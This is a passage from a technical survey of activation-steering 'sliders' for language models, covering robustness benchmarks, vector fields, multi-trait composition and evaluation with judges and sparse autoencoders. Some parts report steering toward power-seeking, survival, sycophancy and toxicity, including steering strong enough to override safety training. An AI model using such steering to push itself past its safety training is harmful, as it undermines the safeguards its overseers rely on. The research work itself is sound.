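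A slider may still be useful for a trait labeled "natural". A trait with an unsteered score of 92 can gain at most 8 points, however good the direction is, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test negative strengths, so an empathy slider might still work well for reducing empathy. A trait labeled "intractable" may also have a working slider, because averaging over layers can hide one that works at only a single layer. A gain of 40 points at one layer in eight, with no gain at the others, averages to 5. For "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, a direction taken from a fine-tuned version of the model did work in the original, so the difficulty was in obtaining the direction. Zeng and colleagues themselves treat the labels as a rough division of the traits.

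Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both of their models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. The clinician traits in the audit fit that conclusion, but the generic traits don't, so a slider that works in one model needs to be tested again in another.

### One setting under changed conditions

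People who deploy a slider usually choose its strength once, then use it on prompts they didn't anticipate. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by choosing a strength on held-out data and fixing it for all later tests. A slider has to pass three gates.

- **Control.** The average probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than without the slider. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the variance across prompts must be at most 0.02.
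- **Ability.** Accuracy on general tests must fall by no more than 0.02.
- **Stress.** Under the worst change of conditions, the probability of the target answer must stay at 80% or more of its value on ordinary prompts.

The changes include a role prompt that describes the test as an evaluation by an AI governance body, option labels 1 and 2 instead of A and B, translation into Chinese, and Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. The table gives the probability of the target answer for differences of means.

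| Behaviour | Model | No slider | Slider | Slider, role prompt | Slider, new labels | Slider, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Hallucination | Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
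| Refusal | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Refusal | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Refusal | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Refusal | Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Ding and colleagues give verdicts on all three gates for refusal, using these sliders and four built from linear probes. All eight fail the control gate. Only the difference-of-means sliders pass the ability gate. The only slider that passes the stress gate is the difference-of-means slider on Gemma-7B.

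The control failures are informative, although the thresholds are strict. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, the slider reaches 0.77 but improves on the unsteered model by only 0.12. The stress failures are harder to interpret. Base64 was the worst condition for all eight sliders, with probabilities close to 0.5, which is chance for a two-option question. These models may be unable to read Base64, in which case no slider could help. The measure also divides the steered score under stress by the steered score on ordinary prompts, so it doesn't account for how the unsteered model performs under stress. Gemma-7B passes partly because its score on ordinary prompts is only 0.58, which can't fall far before reaching chance. If the stress tests had used only role prompts and new labels, all eight sliders would have stayed above the 80% line.

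One of their case studies gives another reason for caution about judging a slider by its geometry, because shifting the activations in a similar way across prompts didn't produce the behaviour. With the probe slider for refusal on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the shifts agreed more closely across prompts under Base64 (0.91) than on ordinary prompts (0.60), but the probability of the target answer fell from 0.75 to 0.49. The shifts may have agreed more closely because the model represents the encoded prompts similarly.

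### A direction that depends on the activation

Li and colleagues argue against using a single fixed direction because the direction that increases a concept may differ from one activation to the next. If it does, any fixed vector will be wrong for some prompts.

Suppose an activation h has two coordinates. The first, h₁, inclines the model to answer "Yes", and the second, h₂, is positive when "Yes" shows the trait and negative when "No" does. The trait's score is then f(h) = h₁h₂. For a prompt with h = (0.2, 1), adding (1, 0) raises the score from 0.2 to 1.2. For a second prompt with h = (0.2, −1), adding the same vector lowers the score from −0.2 to −1.2. The gated sliders change only how much of the vector is added at each token, and their gate is never negative, so at best they would leave the second prompt's score unchanged.

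Their method, Steering Vector Fields, replaces the fixed vector with the gradient of a learned score:

h' = h + α∇f(h)

In the example, the gradient is (h₂, h₁). With α = 1, the first activation moves to (1.2, 1.2) and the second to (−0.8, −0.8), so the scores rise to 1.44 and 0.64. The same setting pushes towards "Yes" on one prompt and "No" on the other.

In the real method, f is a small neural network that Li and colleagues train to distinguish replies with the concept from replies without it. The method works on several layers at once. It rescales each layer's activation, maps it into a shared lower-dimensional space, and applies a layer-specific scale and shift before f computes the score. It then computes the gradient of the score with respect to each layer's original activation and adds the result to that activation. In long replies, it recalculates the directions every few tokens.

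The gains on multiple-choice questions are large. Across seven behaviours in Llama-2-7b-Chat, accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 61.9% for a single-layer difference of means, and 82.2% of prompts moved in the intended direction, compared with 53.5%. On Qwen3-14b, 80.1% of prompts moved in the intended direction, compared with 50.7%.

It is less clear how much of this comes from letting the direction vary. The next table lists right-way shares (%) for simpler versions of the method on Llama-2-7b-Chat.

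| Behaviour | Difference of means, one layer | Varying direction, one layer | Varying directions, layers trained separately | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-seeking | 49.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 87.6 |
| Power-seeking | 64.6 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 77.6 |
| Survival | 62.2 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 78.6 |
| Narcissism | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 87.6 |

At one layer, a varying direction helps a lot with wealth-seeking, does slightly worse on survival and doesn't help with narcissism. Most of the remaining gain appears only when the layers share one score function.

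Li and colleagues also replaced the neural network with a linear score, which makes the direction nearly constant, and accuracy over three behaviours fell to 51.0%. They take this as evidence that the nonlinear score is essential, but a difference of means, which is also a fixed direction, averages 65.0% on the same behaviours, so something else probably went wrong in the linear version.

In free text, vector fields lose nearly all their advantage over a well-trained fixed vector. A judge's overall score, on a scale of 1 to 4, was 2.86 for the full method, 2.82 for BiPO, 2.23 for a single-layer difference of means and 2.20 with no steering. Vector fields held up better when the prompts changed. Many prompts in the hallucination training data contained false claims, so Li and colleagues rewrote them to be accurate and retested the same sliders. BiPO, set to reduce hallucination, raised the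 hallucination score from 1.50 to 1.90, while the vector field lowered it to 1.34. BiPO may have learned to reject a question's premise whether or not it was true.

A vector field is harder to inspect than a fixed direction because the vector it adds depends on the activation. A researcher can calculate a fixed direction's overlap with another concept's direction once for all prompts at that layer, but a vector field's overlap changes with each activation. The size of the push changes too, since the same α moves an activation further where the score is steeper. The slider's label now describes a neural network's score, and following the gradient will raise that score through any cue that accompanied the concept in training, possibly a different cue on each prompt. Users would still see one control with one name, but a researcher who had tested it on some prompts would know less about what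 it adds on others than they would with a fixed direction.

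## Moving several sliders at once

Suppose a user wants a letter to be both formal and polite, and turns up a slider for each. If both sliders act at the same layer, the software adds both vectors:

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Here v₁ is the formality direction and v₂ is the politeness direction, both of length 1. The formality reading, measured along v₁, rises by α₁ + α₂c, where c is the cosine similarity between the two directions. If c is 0.5 and both strengths are 4, the formality reading rises by 4 + 4 × 0.5 = 6, although the user asked for 4. The politeness reading also rises by 6. If c were −0.5, each reading would rise by only 2.

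Overlaps nearly this large occur in real models. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the directions for five tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was 0.46 between casual and empathetic, and −0.45 between concise and expert, so pushing concise and expert by 4 each would raise each reading by only 2.2. The paper also found that the same pair can be almost perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so a cosine measured at one layer may not hold at others.

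Even perpendicular sliders share the same working range, because their combined push is longer than any single push. Two perpendicular pushes of 4 have a combined length of 5.7, and five have a combined length of 8.9. A strength that is safe for one slider may therefore break the text when four others are on.

### What orthogonalising repairs

The standard fix is to subtract from v₂ the part that lies along v₁, which here gives v₂ − 0.5v₁, and rescale the result to length 1. Moving this new politeness slider no longer changes the formality reading. But moving the formality slider by 4 still raises the reading along the original politeness direction by 2, because v₁ hasn't changed. Subtracting from v₁ the part that lies along v₂ would instead stop the formality slider from changing the politeness reading, but the politeness slider would still change the formality reading.

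The new politeness slider has also lost whatever the two concepts share. This loss is tolerable at a cosine of 0.5, but at 0.9 only 44% of the vector's length is left before rescaling, and much of that could be noise.

Another option is to keep both directions and correct the strengths. To raise the formality reading by 4 and leave politeness where it was, we solve

α₁ + 0.5α₂ = 4 and 0.5α₁ + α₂ = 0

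which gives α₁ = 5.33 and α₂ = −2.67. This treats the two concepts equally, at the price of a slightly longer push (4.6 instead of 4).

Both repairs work only at the layer that receives the vectors, because later layers are non-linear. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(a + b − 5), where a and b are the readings along two perpendicular directions and both start at zero. Raising only one reading to 4 gives an output of 0, but raising both to 4 gives 3, so testing each slider alone would miss this effect.

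Rescaling the stream also causes interference between sliders. If the stream has length 10 and one slider adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, that vector's length is 71% of the new total length. If a second slider adds another vector of length 10, perpendicular to both, the figure falls to 58%, so the first slider has less effect after rescaling.

There is weak evidence of such interference in practice. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined several pairs of vectors in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One pair controlled the output language and conciseness. The cosine similarity between these two vectors was close to zero at most depths, but steering with both scored lower on average than a prompt that asked for the same two things. Kang and colleagues suspect that the vectors overlap slightly in the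 late layers, but they had added both in the first half of each model. Prompting may also just be better at this task.

### Sequential Adaptive Steering

Hoppe and colleagues' personality sliders act at different layers. A slider at an early layer changes the activations that reach every later layer, so a probe trained on ordinary activations may point in the wrong direction once an earlier slider is on. Their method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, includes these changes in the training data.

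1. For each Big Five trait, they take about 10,000 texts, half high in the trait and half low, and train a logistic probe on the activations to get the slider's direction.
2. They choose the layer, from the middle of the model, with the highest Fisher ratio, (μ₊ − μ₋)² / (s₊² + s₋²). The symbols are those of the separation measure d′, and the ratio is half the square of d′, so it rewards the same thing.
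3. They train one trait's probe on ordinary activations. For the next trait, they mix ordinary activations with activations recorded while the earlier slider is on at random strengths. Each later probe gets the same treatment with all the earlier sliders.
4. They search for the strength that shifts the trait most without breaking their 50% limit on perplexity or lowering F1, their score for the quality of the text, by 25%. The lower limit is the smallest strength with a statistically significant effect.

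The layer choice uses a separate set of short sentences, because longer texts dilute the trait with other content. (The paper's appendix gives a different rule, under which the layer with the best probe accuracy wins.)

The covariance-corrected formula for a direction shows why step 3 should reduce overlap. Suppose the extraversion slider points along (1, 0), and high and low agreeableness differ on average by (1, 1). If both coordinates have a variance of 1 within each class, the agreeableness probe points along (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with extraversion. Turning on the extraversion slider for half the training texts, at random strengths between −6 and 6 that are unrelated to agreeableness, raises the variance of the first coordinate from 1 to 7. The probe then points along (1/7, 1), and its cosine with extraversion falls to 0.14.

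Hoppe and colleagues report much lower cosines after retraining. But as with ordinary orthogonalising, the change is one-sided, because later probes adapt to earlier sliders and the earliest slider keeps everything it shared with the others.

The method was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness as simultaneous targets. Trait scores run from 1 to 5.

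| Version | Perplexity | F1 | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.95 | 0.065 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Full method | 14.54 | 0.050 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Independent probes, chained | 27.16 | 0.039 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Random layers | 14.79 | 0.055 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

The full method moves all three traits a long way. Chaining independently trained probes moves them a little and nearly triples perplexity, far beyond the method's limit. A user would turn those sliders down, so the row overstates the damage they would do in practice. But Hoppe and colleagues also plot trait scores against perplexity, and the full method does better at any given perplexity.

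In the random-layers row, the traits hardly change and extraversion moves slightly in the wrong direction, although perplexity rises as much as with the full method. Choosing the layers well seems to matter at least as much as retraining the probes.

### Did the three traits move independently?

Hoppe and colleagues describe control of the traits as nearly independent, but I think the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the traits changed.

 

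To show that the sliders are independent, they would need to move one while holding the others still, and repeat this for several combinations. They report numbers for only one target profile, which a single persona could produce. The steered model called itself "a total drama queen" when asked about worrying, and a diva who had to be the star of the show when asked about having few artistic interests. A loud, dramatic character would score high on extraversion and neuroticism and low on agreeableness, so one direction for melodrama might have produced all three shifts. A profile that is outgoing, calm and disagreeable would be a better test.

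The measurements are also narrow. The questionnaire answers were under 15 words long, and GPT-4 was the only judge. The table has no error bars. The probes were trained in only one order, although the order determines which sliders adapt to which.

Moving the sliders together also raised perplexity by 46% and lowered F1 by 23%, both just within the limits. Some of the rise in perplexity may come from the unusual style rather than broken text. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that the safe strength for each trait falls as more traits become active.

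### Causal-Steer: cleaner directions, then plain addition

Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, focus on finding a clean direction for each style, then simply add the directions together. They start with texts in two styles, such as formal and informal, which need not cover the same topics. For each style they train a LoRA, a small removable change to the model's weights. The training makes the model's internal states more similar for texts in the same style and less similar for texts in different styles.

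They then give the same input to the model with and without the LoRA, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

Δ = f(model with LoRA, d) − f(model without LoRA, d)

Here d is the input and f is the average output of a layer's feed-forward step over the tokens the model generates. Much of the content should cancel because the input is the same. But the two replies can still differ in length or substance, and the LoRA can pick up any difference between the two datasets.

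To combine the differences, Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of the informal ones and keep only the eight main axes of variation. They then take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the resulting points. The median limits the influence of outliers. In one dimension, for example, the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 have a mean of 3 but a median of 1.

GPT-4.1 scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's outputs from 1 to 10. The formality slider reached 8.61 at the formal end and 2.22 at the informal end, compared with 6.83 and 2.30 for a difference-of-means direction. The advantage was small for conceptual complexity, with 8.42 and 2.77 compared with 8.00 and 2.85. Both scores changed roughly in proportion to slider strength over a wide range.

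Averaging over tokens mattered more than any other component of the procedure. When Wang and colleagues used only the last token, the "complex" end of the slider scored 4.26 for difficulty and the "simple" end scored 4.73, so the slider no longer worked. Removing any other component changed the difficulty scores by about half a point at most.

When Wang and colleagues moved the formality and complexity sliders together, both scores changed smoothly, but turning up either slider raised both scores. They attribute this to a natural link between advanced ideas and formal language. That is plausible, but a shared component in the two vectors would produce the same result. Either way, the overlap is a problem for someone who wants a formal notice in simple words.

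The sparseness of high-dimensional spaces, one of the stated reasons for adding the vectors, gives little reason to expect independent sliders. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.02, but directions for related concepts aren't random.

### ORBIT: one rotation for several traits

Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, rotates the activation once for all the chosen traits. For each trait, it uses two perpendicular axes, the difference of means and the main remaining axis along which the contrast pairs differ. Together, the axes for all the traits span a small subspace, and ORBIT changes only the part of each activation that lies inside it.

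It then takes the reading sₖ along each trait's main axis bₖ and computes a gate:

gₖ = max(0, −sₖ)

If a trait's reading is already positive, its gate is zero. The inside part keeps its length but now points along Σ gₖbₖ.

Suppose two traits have perpendicular main axes, and the inside part has readings of −3 and −4 on them and 0 on all other axes. The gates are 3 and 4, the length is 5, and the new readings are 3 and 4, so both traits have switched from opposed to present. If the readings are instead 3 and −4, the gates are 0 and 4 and the new readings are 0 and 5, so steering towards the missing trait has erased the one already there. This follows from the algorithm as Ghasemi and colleagues list it, although they also say the rotation may reduce to a single trait's plane, which would avoid the problem.

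ORBIT stands for Orthogonal Rotation-Based Intervention Technique, but it leaves the angles between the trait axes inside the subspace unchanged. The rotation has no strength setting, so by itself ORBIT can only be turned on or off. An optional boost adds a multiple of each trait's difference vector after the rotation, and a user could adjust that multiple.

The table shows the average scores, from 0 to 10, that GPT-4o-mini gave Llama-3.1-8B for the target traits. ToneBank covers tones such as casual and expert, and TraitFactory covers traits such as empathy and deception.

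| Benchmark | Traits at once | No steering | Plain addition | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank | 1 | 3.86 | 5.80 | 6.14 |
| ToneBank | 2 | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 |
| ToneBank | 3 | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |
| TraitFactory | 1 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 2.91 |
| TraitFactory | 2 | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |
| TraitFactory | 3 | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

ORBIT beats plain addition in five of the six rows. But ORBIT acts at every layer and plain addition at only one, so the rotation may not be the only reason for the better results.

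On ToneBank, the unsteered scores rise from 3.86 to 5.16 as the number of traits increases from one to three, and the other two models show the same pattern. The scores should stay about the same, because Ghasemi and colleagues test every combination of five traits and each trait counts equally. The judge probably rates a text differently when it has to rate more traits at once, so comparing scores within a row is safer than comparing them between rows.

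A stricter measure is the geometric mean of the changes in the target traits, made negative if any trait fails to improve. On ToneBank, ORBIT's score falls from 2.94 for one tone to 0.92 for two and 0.24 for three. The score for plain addition falls from 2.54 to 0.26 and −0.07.

Ghasemi and colleagues also tried rotating for one trait and then another. Rotating for empathy and then sycophancy left the empathy score at 6.75, the same as without steering, while the reverse order raised it to 7.31. Sycophancy stayed near 2 in both cases. ORBIT raised empathy to 8.75 and sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44. All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests only about 16 replies per setting, so the effect of order could be chance.

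### Training the strengths together

ORBIT did much worse in a comparison by another team. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) combined nine output languages with 14 behavioural targets, such as formal or humorous text, in nine models. Each reply gets a score out of 100, which is low if the reply is in the wrong language, lacks the target behaviour or isn't relevant to the question.

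| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| Plain addition | 49.6 |
| Separately trained gates | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first fixed | 78.3 |
| Jointly trained gates | 82.5 |

The gates calculate each direction's strength from the current activation. Unlike the gates in Prompt Steering Replacement, they can output negative values. Joint training starts from the separately trained gates and adjusts them with both directions switched on, using replies that have both qualities.

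The directions are the same fixed differences of means whether the gates train separately or together, so the cosines between them can't explain the gap between 64.8 and 82.5. Those cosines are also low on average, which fits a wider finding that cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly. On Llama-3.1-8B, joint training reduced the share of positions where the two gates had the same sign from 71% to 39%, so at most positions one gate now adds its direction while the other subtracts its own.

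Constant strengths also reduced accuracy more when vectors were combined. Across two Llama models, average accuracy on four knowledge and reasoning tests was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant vector and 41.6% with two. With jointly trained gates, it was 63.9%.

These gates set the strengths themselves, so the user can't adjust them. Each combination of controls also needs its own joint training. One training run takes little compute, but five controls that can each be off, low or high have 232 settings with at least two in use. Training for each combination therefore brings back much of the combinatorial problem that sliders were supposed to solve.

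## Testing whether the intended behaviour moves

The most basic test of a slider is whether moving it changes the behaviour it is labelled with. Researchers usually measure that change as a shift in probability between two fixed answers, a classifier's score on free text, or a judge's score against a rubric. The choice of measure can determine which slider looks better. For example, Li and colleagues' vector fields clearly beat BiPO on multiple-choice questions but scored almost the same as BiPO on free text.

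### Two fixed answers

This measure is cheap because the model doesn't have to write anything. The researcher takes m, the same logit difference as in the prompt-by-prompt tests, and can turn it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Here p is the probability of the answer showing the behaviour, divided by the combined probability of the two options. It changes smoothly, so researchers can use it to detect small effects and to compare many layers and strengths.

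A user would not notice some changes in m. Raising m from −8 to −4 is a bigger shift than most sliders achieve, but it raises p only from 0.03% to 1.8%, so the model still almost always gives the other answer.

The measure also leaves out every other token. Suppose "A" and "B" have probabilities of 60% and 30% without the slider, and 0.6% and 0.1% with it, because the slider has moved nearly all the probability to gibberish. Then p rises from 67% to 86%, although the model has stopped answering the question. Even when the model answers, the letter it chooses may not predict what it would write, as in Cao and colleagues' buried-gold example.

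### A classifier's score on free text

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested sliders on summaries of dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. They used thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and computed each direction as a difference of means, from 100 contrast pairs for most properties and 49 for each topic. The sentiment pairs were single sentences, so the sentiment slider had to carry over to summaries of whole articles.

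The table gives their results for the smallest Llama model on news articles. Positive strengths should make a summary more focused on the topic, more positive, simpler or more toxic. Topic and toxicity scores run from 0 to 1 and sentiment from −1 to 1. Readability is an estimated US school grade, so a lower score means simpler text.

| Property | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
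|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The sliders for topic, sentiment and readability worked on all the models and datasets. Toxicity hardly changed until steering was strong enough to damage the text, which Braun and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training. On a small model, steering could shift topic and sentiment further than prompting, but prompting was better at making summaries more complex. On larger models, the two were about equally strong.

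This looks more encouraging than the earlier multiple-choice experiments, in which about a third of prompts moved the wrong way. But the comparison is rough, because Braun and colleagues didn't run a multiple-choice version of the same sliders, and sentiment may simply be easier to steer than a trait like wealth-seeking. An average over 250 summaries can also hide any that moved the wrong way.

The toxicity result better shows what free-text tests add. In a multiple-choice test, a slider only has to make a toxic option more probable. To produce a toxic summary, it has to keep influencing the model for dozens of tokens while the sentences stay coherent. When the slider was strong enough to overcome the safety training, the models often repeated toxic words instead of writing summaries.

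A classifier brings problems of its own. The sentiment row averages two scorers, a list of words with fixed ratings and a trained neural classifier. The word list rates the discouraging prompt as more negative than the slider at −1 (−0.42 against −0.29), while the neural classifier rates it as less negative (−0.18 against −0.32). The average is −0.30 for both, which hides the disagreement. For toxicity at strength 2, one classifier gives 0.27 and another gives 0.04. (The paper's combined readability figures average two scales that run in opposite directions, so the table uses only the school grade.)

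Classifiers can also give broken text higher scores, so relying on them alone can lead to choosing too high a strength. Braun and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge summaries generated at different strengths and compared its scores with the automatic ones. Between strengths 1 and 2, the readability classifier's score rose slightly, from 0.0 to 0.2, while GPT-5-mini's fluency score fell from 0.93 to 0.45.

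A fluent summary may also be false, even if a sentiment classifier would count it as a success. One article described public criticism of Finnair over its statements about flying in Ukrainian airspace. With the sentiment slider at 1.5, the summary began with the claim that people had praised the airline for reassuring its passengers.

### Combining the slider with a prompt

Braun and colleagues got the strongest control by combining steering with prompting. On Gemma 3 12B, steering strengths of ±0.5 with a matching prompt moved average sentiment to about ±0.5, whereas steering alone needed strengths of about ±1.5. On Llama 3B, only the combination raised toxicity strongly at moderate strengths. The combination also damaged the text more than steering alone at the same strength, especially beyond ±1, but at moderate strengths it gave the best balance of control and quality.

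The slider's contribution is hard to isolate because the prompt also changed, from discouraging to neutral to encouraging, as the strength crossed zero. Some of the shift at ±0.5 must therefore come from the prompt. The cleanest comparison would use the encouraging prompt throughout and vary only the slider's strength.

### AxBench: the concepts and the data

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that uses a judge to compare steering methods over hundreds of concepts. They took the concepts from written descriptions of directions in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2B model and two in the 9B model. Each concept therefore had a matching autoencoder direction, at least according to the direction's description.

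They generated the data as follows.

1. GPT-4o-mini decides whether a concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the researchers draw instructions of that kind from a pool.
2. GPT-4o-mini writes 72 replies that work the concept in. These are the positive examples.
3. The Gemma model under study answers 72 instructions drawn from all three kinds, with no mention of the concept. These are the negative examples, and all concepts share them.
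4. For the detection test only, GPT-4o-mini also writes "hard negatives", which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might mention a savings bank.

This makes it easy to add concepts, but the two groups differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a direction computed from them may capture GPT-4o-mini's style. For a coding concept, it may also capture code in general. The hard negatives help reveal such a direction in the detection test, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too.

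### Two tests and one score

In the detection test, each method gives every token in a text a reading, and the highest reading becomes the text's score. Wu and colleagues compare methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. Using the highest reading makes sense for a concept that appears in a single phrase, but a mistakenly high reading on one token can produce a false alarm.

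The steering test uses ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary user requests. The model answers each instruction at every strength, and a judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, slightly below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero.

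Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from their own tests, which used the same scoring. With an "alcohol" direction switched on, a model asked how to say "good evening" in French answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. The reply got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" direction, a model asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, recommended the sights of Beijing. That reply got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

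Each reply can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since every non-zero score is at least 1, an average of 0.24 means that at least 76% of replies scored zero on at least one criterion.

Wu and colleagues split each concept's ten instructions in half. They choose the strength with the best overall score on five and report the score on the other five. This prevents a lucky choice from inflating the reported score, but five replies scored this coarsely give a noisy estimate of the best strength. The noise probably lowers steering methods' scores a little by leading to badly chosen strengths. It doesn't affect prompting in this way, because a prompt has no strength to choose.

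The judge can also score too literally. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards "training" and asked for a picture of a house made from text characters. The model built the house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the judge gave the reply zero for the concept. It also gave zero to a reply about a hungry horse when the concept was "cavalry", and to a code comment in Spanish when the concept was "Spain". By contrast, Taimeskhanov and colleagues' judge gave scores that were too high.

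### The 2025 ranking

Prompting scored highest on the steering test, followed by fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect and to steer, was the only direction-based method competitive with them. The scores averaged over the four layers were 0.89 for prompting, 0.54 for ReFT-r1 and 0.24 for the difference of means. Sparse autoencoders scored lower still. RePS later improved on ReFT-r1, but prompting still scored higher at most layers.

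The methods ranked quite differently on detection. Those based on directions did best, including the difference of means, which had steered poorly. Sparse autoencoders fell behind on this test too.

Because the descriptions of the autoencoder directions might be wrong, Wu and colleagues also tested a second version that didn't use them. They instead used the labelled training texts to choose the direction whose activity best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, but autoencoders still weren't competitive.

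### The case for sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen blame much of this deficit on how researchers had selected and labelled the directions. AxBench took its descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue where language models had written the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took their labels from people, using the tags on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as sports, law and cooking.

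For each autoencoder direction in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the direction was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted it as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They scored each pairing of a direction with a tag by

F = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts that the direction flags, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of untagged posts it flags. With w = 1 this is the usual F1 score. Their setting of w penalises false positives heavily, and for a tag on 1% of posts w is about 10.

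Suppose 50 of 5,000 posts have the tag "baseball". A direction that catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 10 others has an ordinary F1 of 0.80, but its score falls to 0.42 when w is 10. A direction that catches only 25 and flags no others scores 0.67 on both measures. The method therefore favours directions that are rarely active on posts without the tag.

They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and directions with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs. To steer, they fixed the direction's activity at one of 20 values from 100 to 575. They scored 20 replies at each value. They then repeatedly chose the best value using three-quarters of the instructions and tested it on the rest.

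On several forums, the selected directions scored about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the directions nearly matched it on the concept score alone.

Their other results support the view that selection and labelling matter. They tested 100 random directions with their Neuronpedia labels, which scored about as poorly as the autoencoders in AxBench. The directions they had selected beat the random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain comes from choosing better directions, not just from labelling them better. They also point to the choice of strength, stating that AxBench used one strength for all directions, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept.

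The comparison with LoRA is less convincing because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, and tags like "baseball" are simpler. Prompting also scored higher on the tags, so LoRA or a difference of means might have scored higher too if Jørgensen and Hansen had run them on the same tags.

Jørgensen and Hansen also addressed a different question from AxBench's, because they searched for pairs that matched well and dropped the rest. Someone who wants a formality slider can't use a baseball slider instead, however well it works. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to find a direction for each fixed concept, the results were still poor. Both findings can be true, because some autoencoder directions steer well and have accurate labels, but there may be none for the concept a user wants. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with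 these directions as "controlled" damage, more useful for research than for products.

### Controls for a sound test

Adding almost any sufficiently long vector will change a model's text, so a researcher should compare the slider with random directions of the same length, added at the same layer and scored for the same concept. If twenty random vectors raise the formality score nearly as much as the formality direction does, there is no particular reason to label the slider "formality". A stricter control is to shuffle the labels on the training texts and compute a direction in the usual way, so that the vector still comes from real activations. Jørgensen and Hansen scored each of their random autoencoder directions for its own label, which tests the selection method but not whether any vector of that length would have the same effect.

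The test prompts should be new, and preferably of a different kind from the training texts. For a slider trained on single sentences, news summaries are a harder and more realistic test than more sentences from the same generator. The rest of the procedure should also be tested on settings that weren't used to tune it. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned theirs on one layer and seven forums, then tested it on a second layer and four other forums.

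Choosing a slider's strength and testing it require separate data, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. For example, a useless slider might produce replies that score 1.5 one time in five and zero otherwise, whatever its strength. The true average is 0.3, but with 20 independent replies at each of 20 strengths, the highest average will be about 0.57 by chance. Fresh prompts at that strength would average about 0.3.

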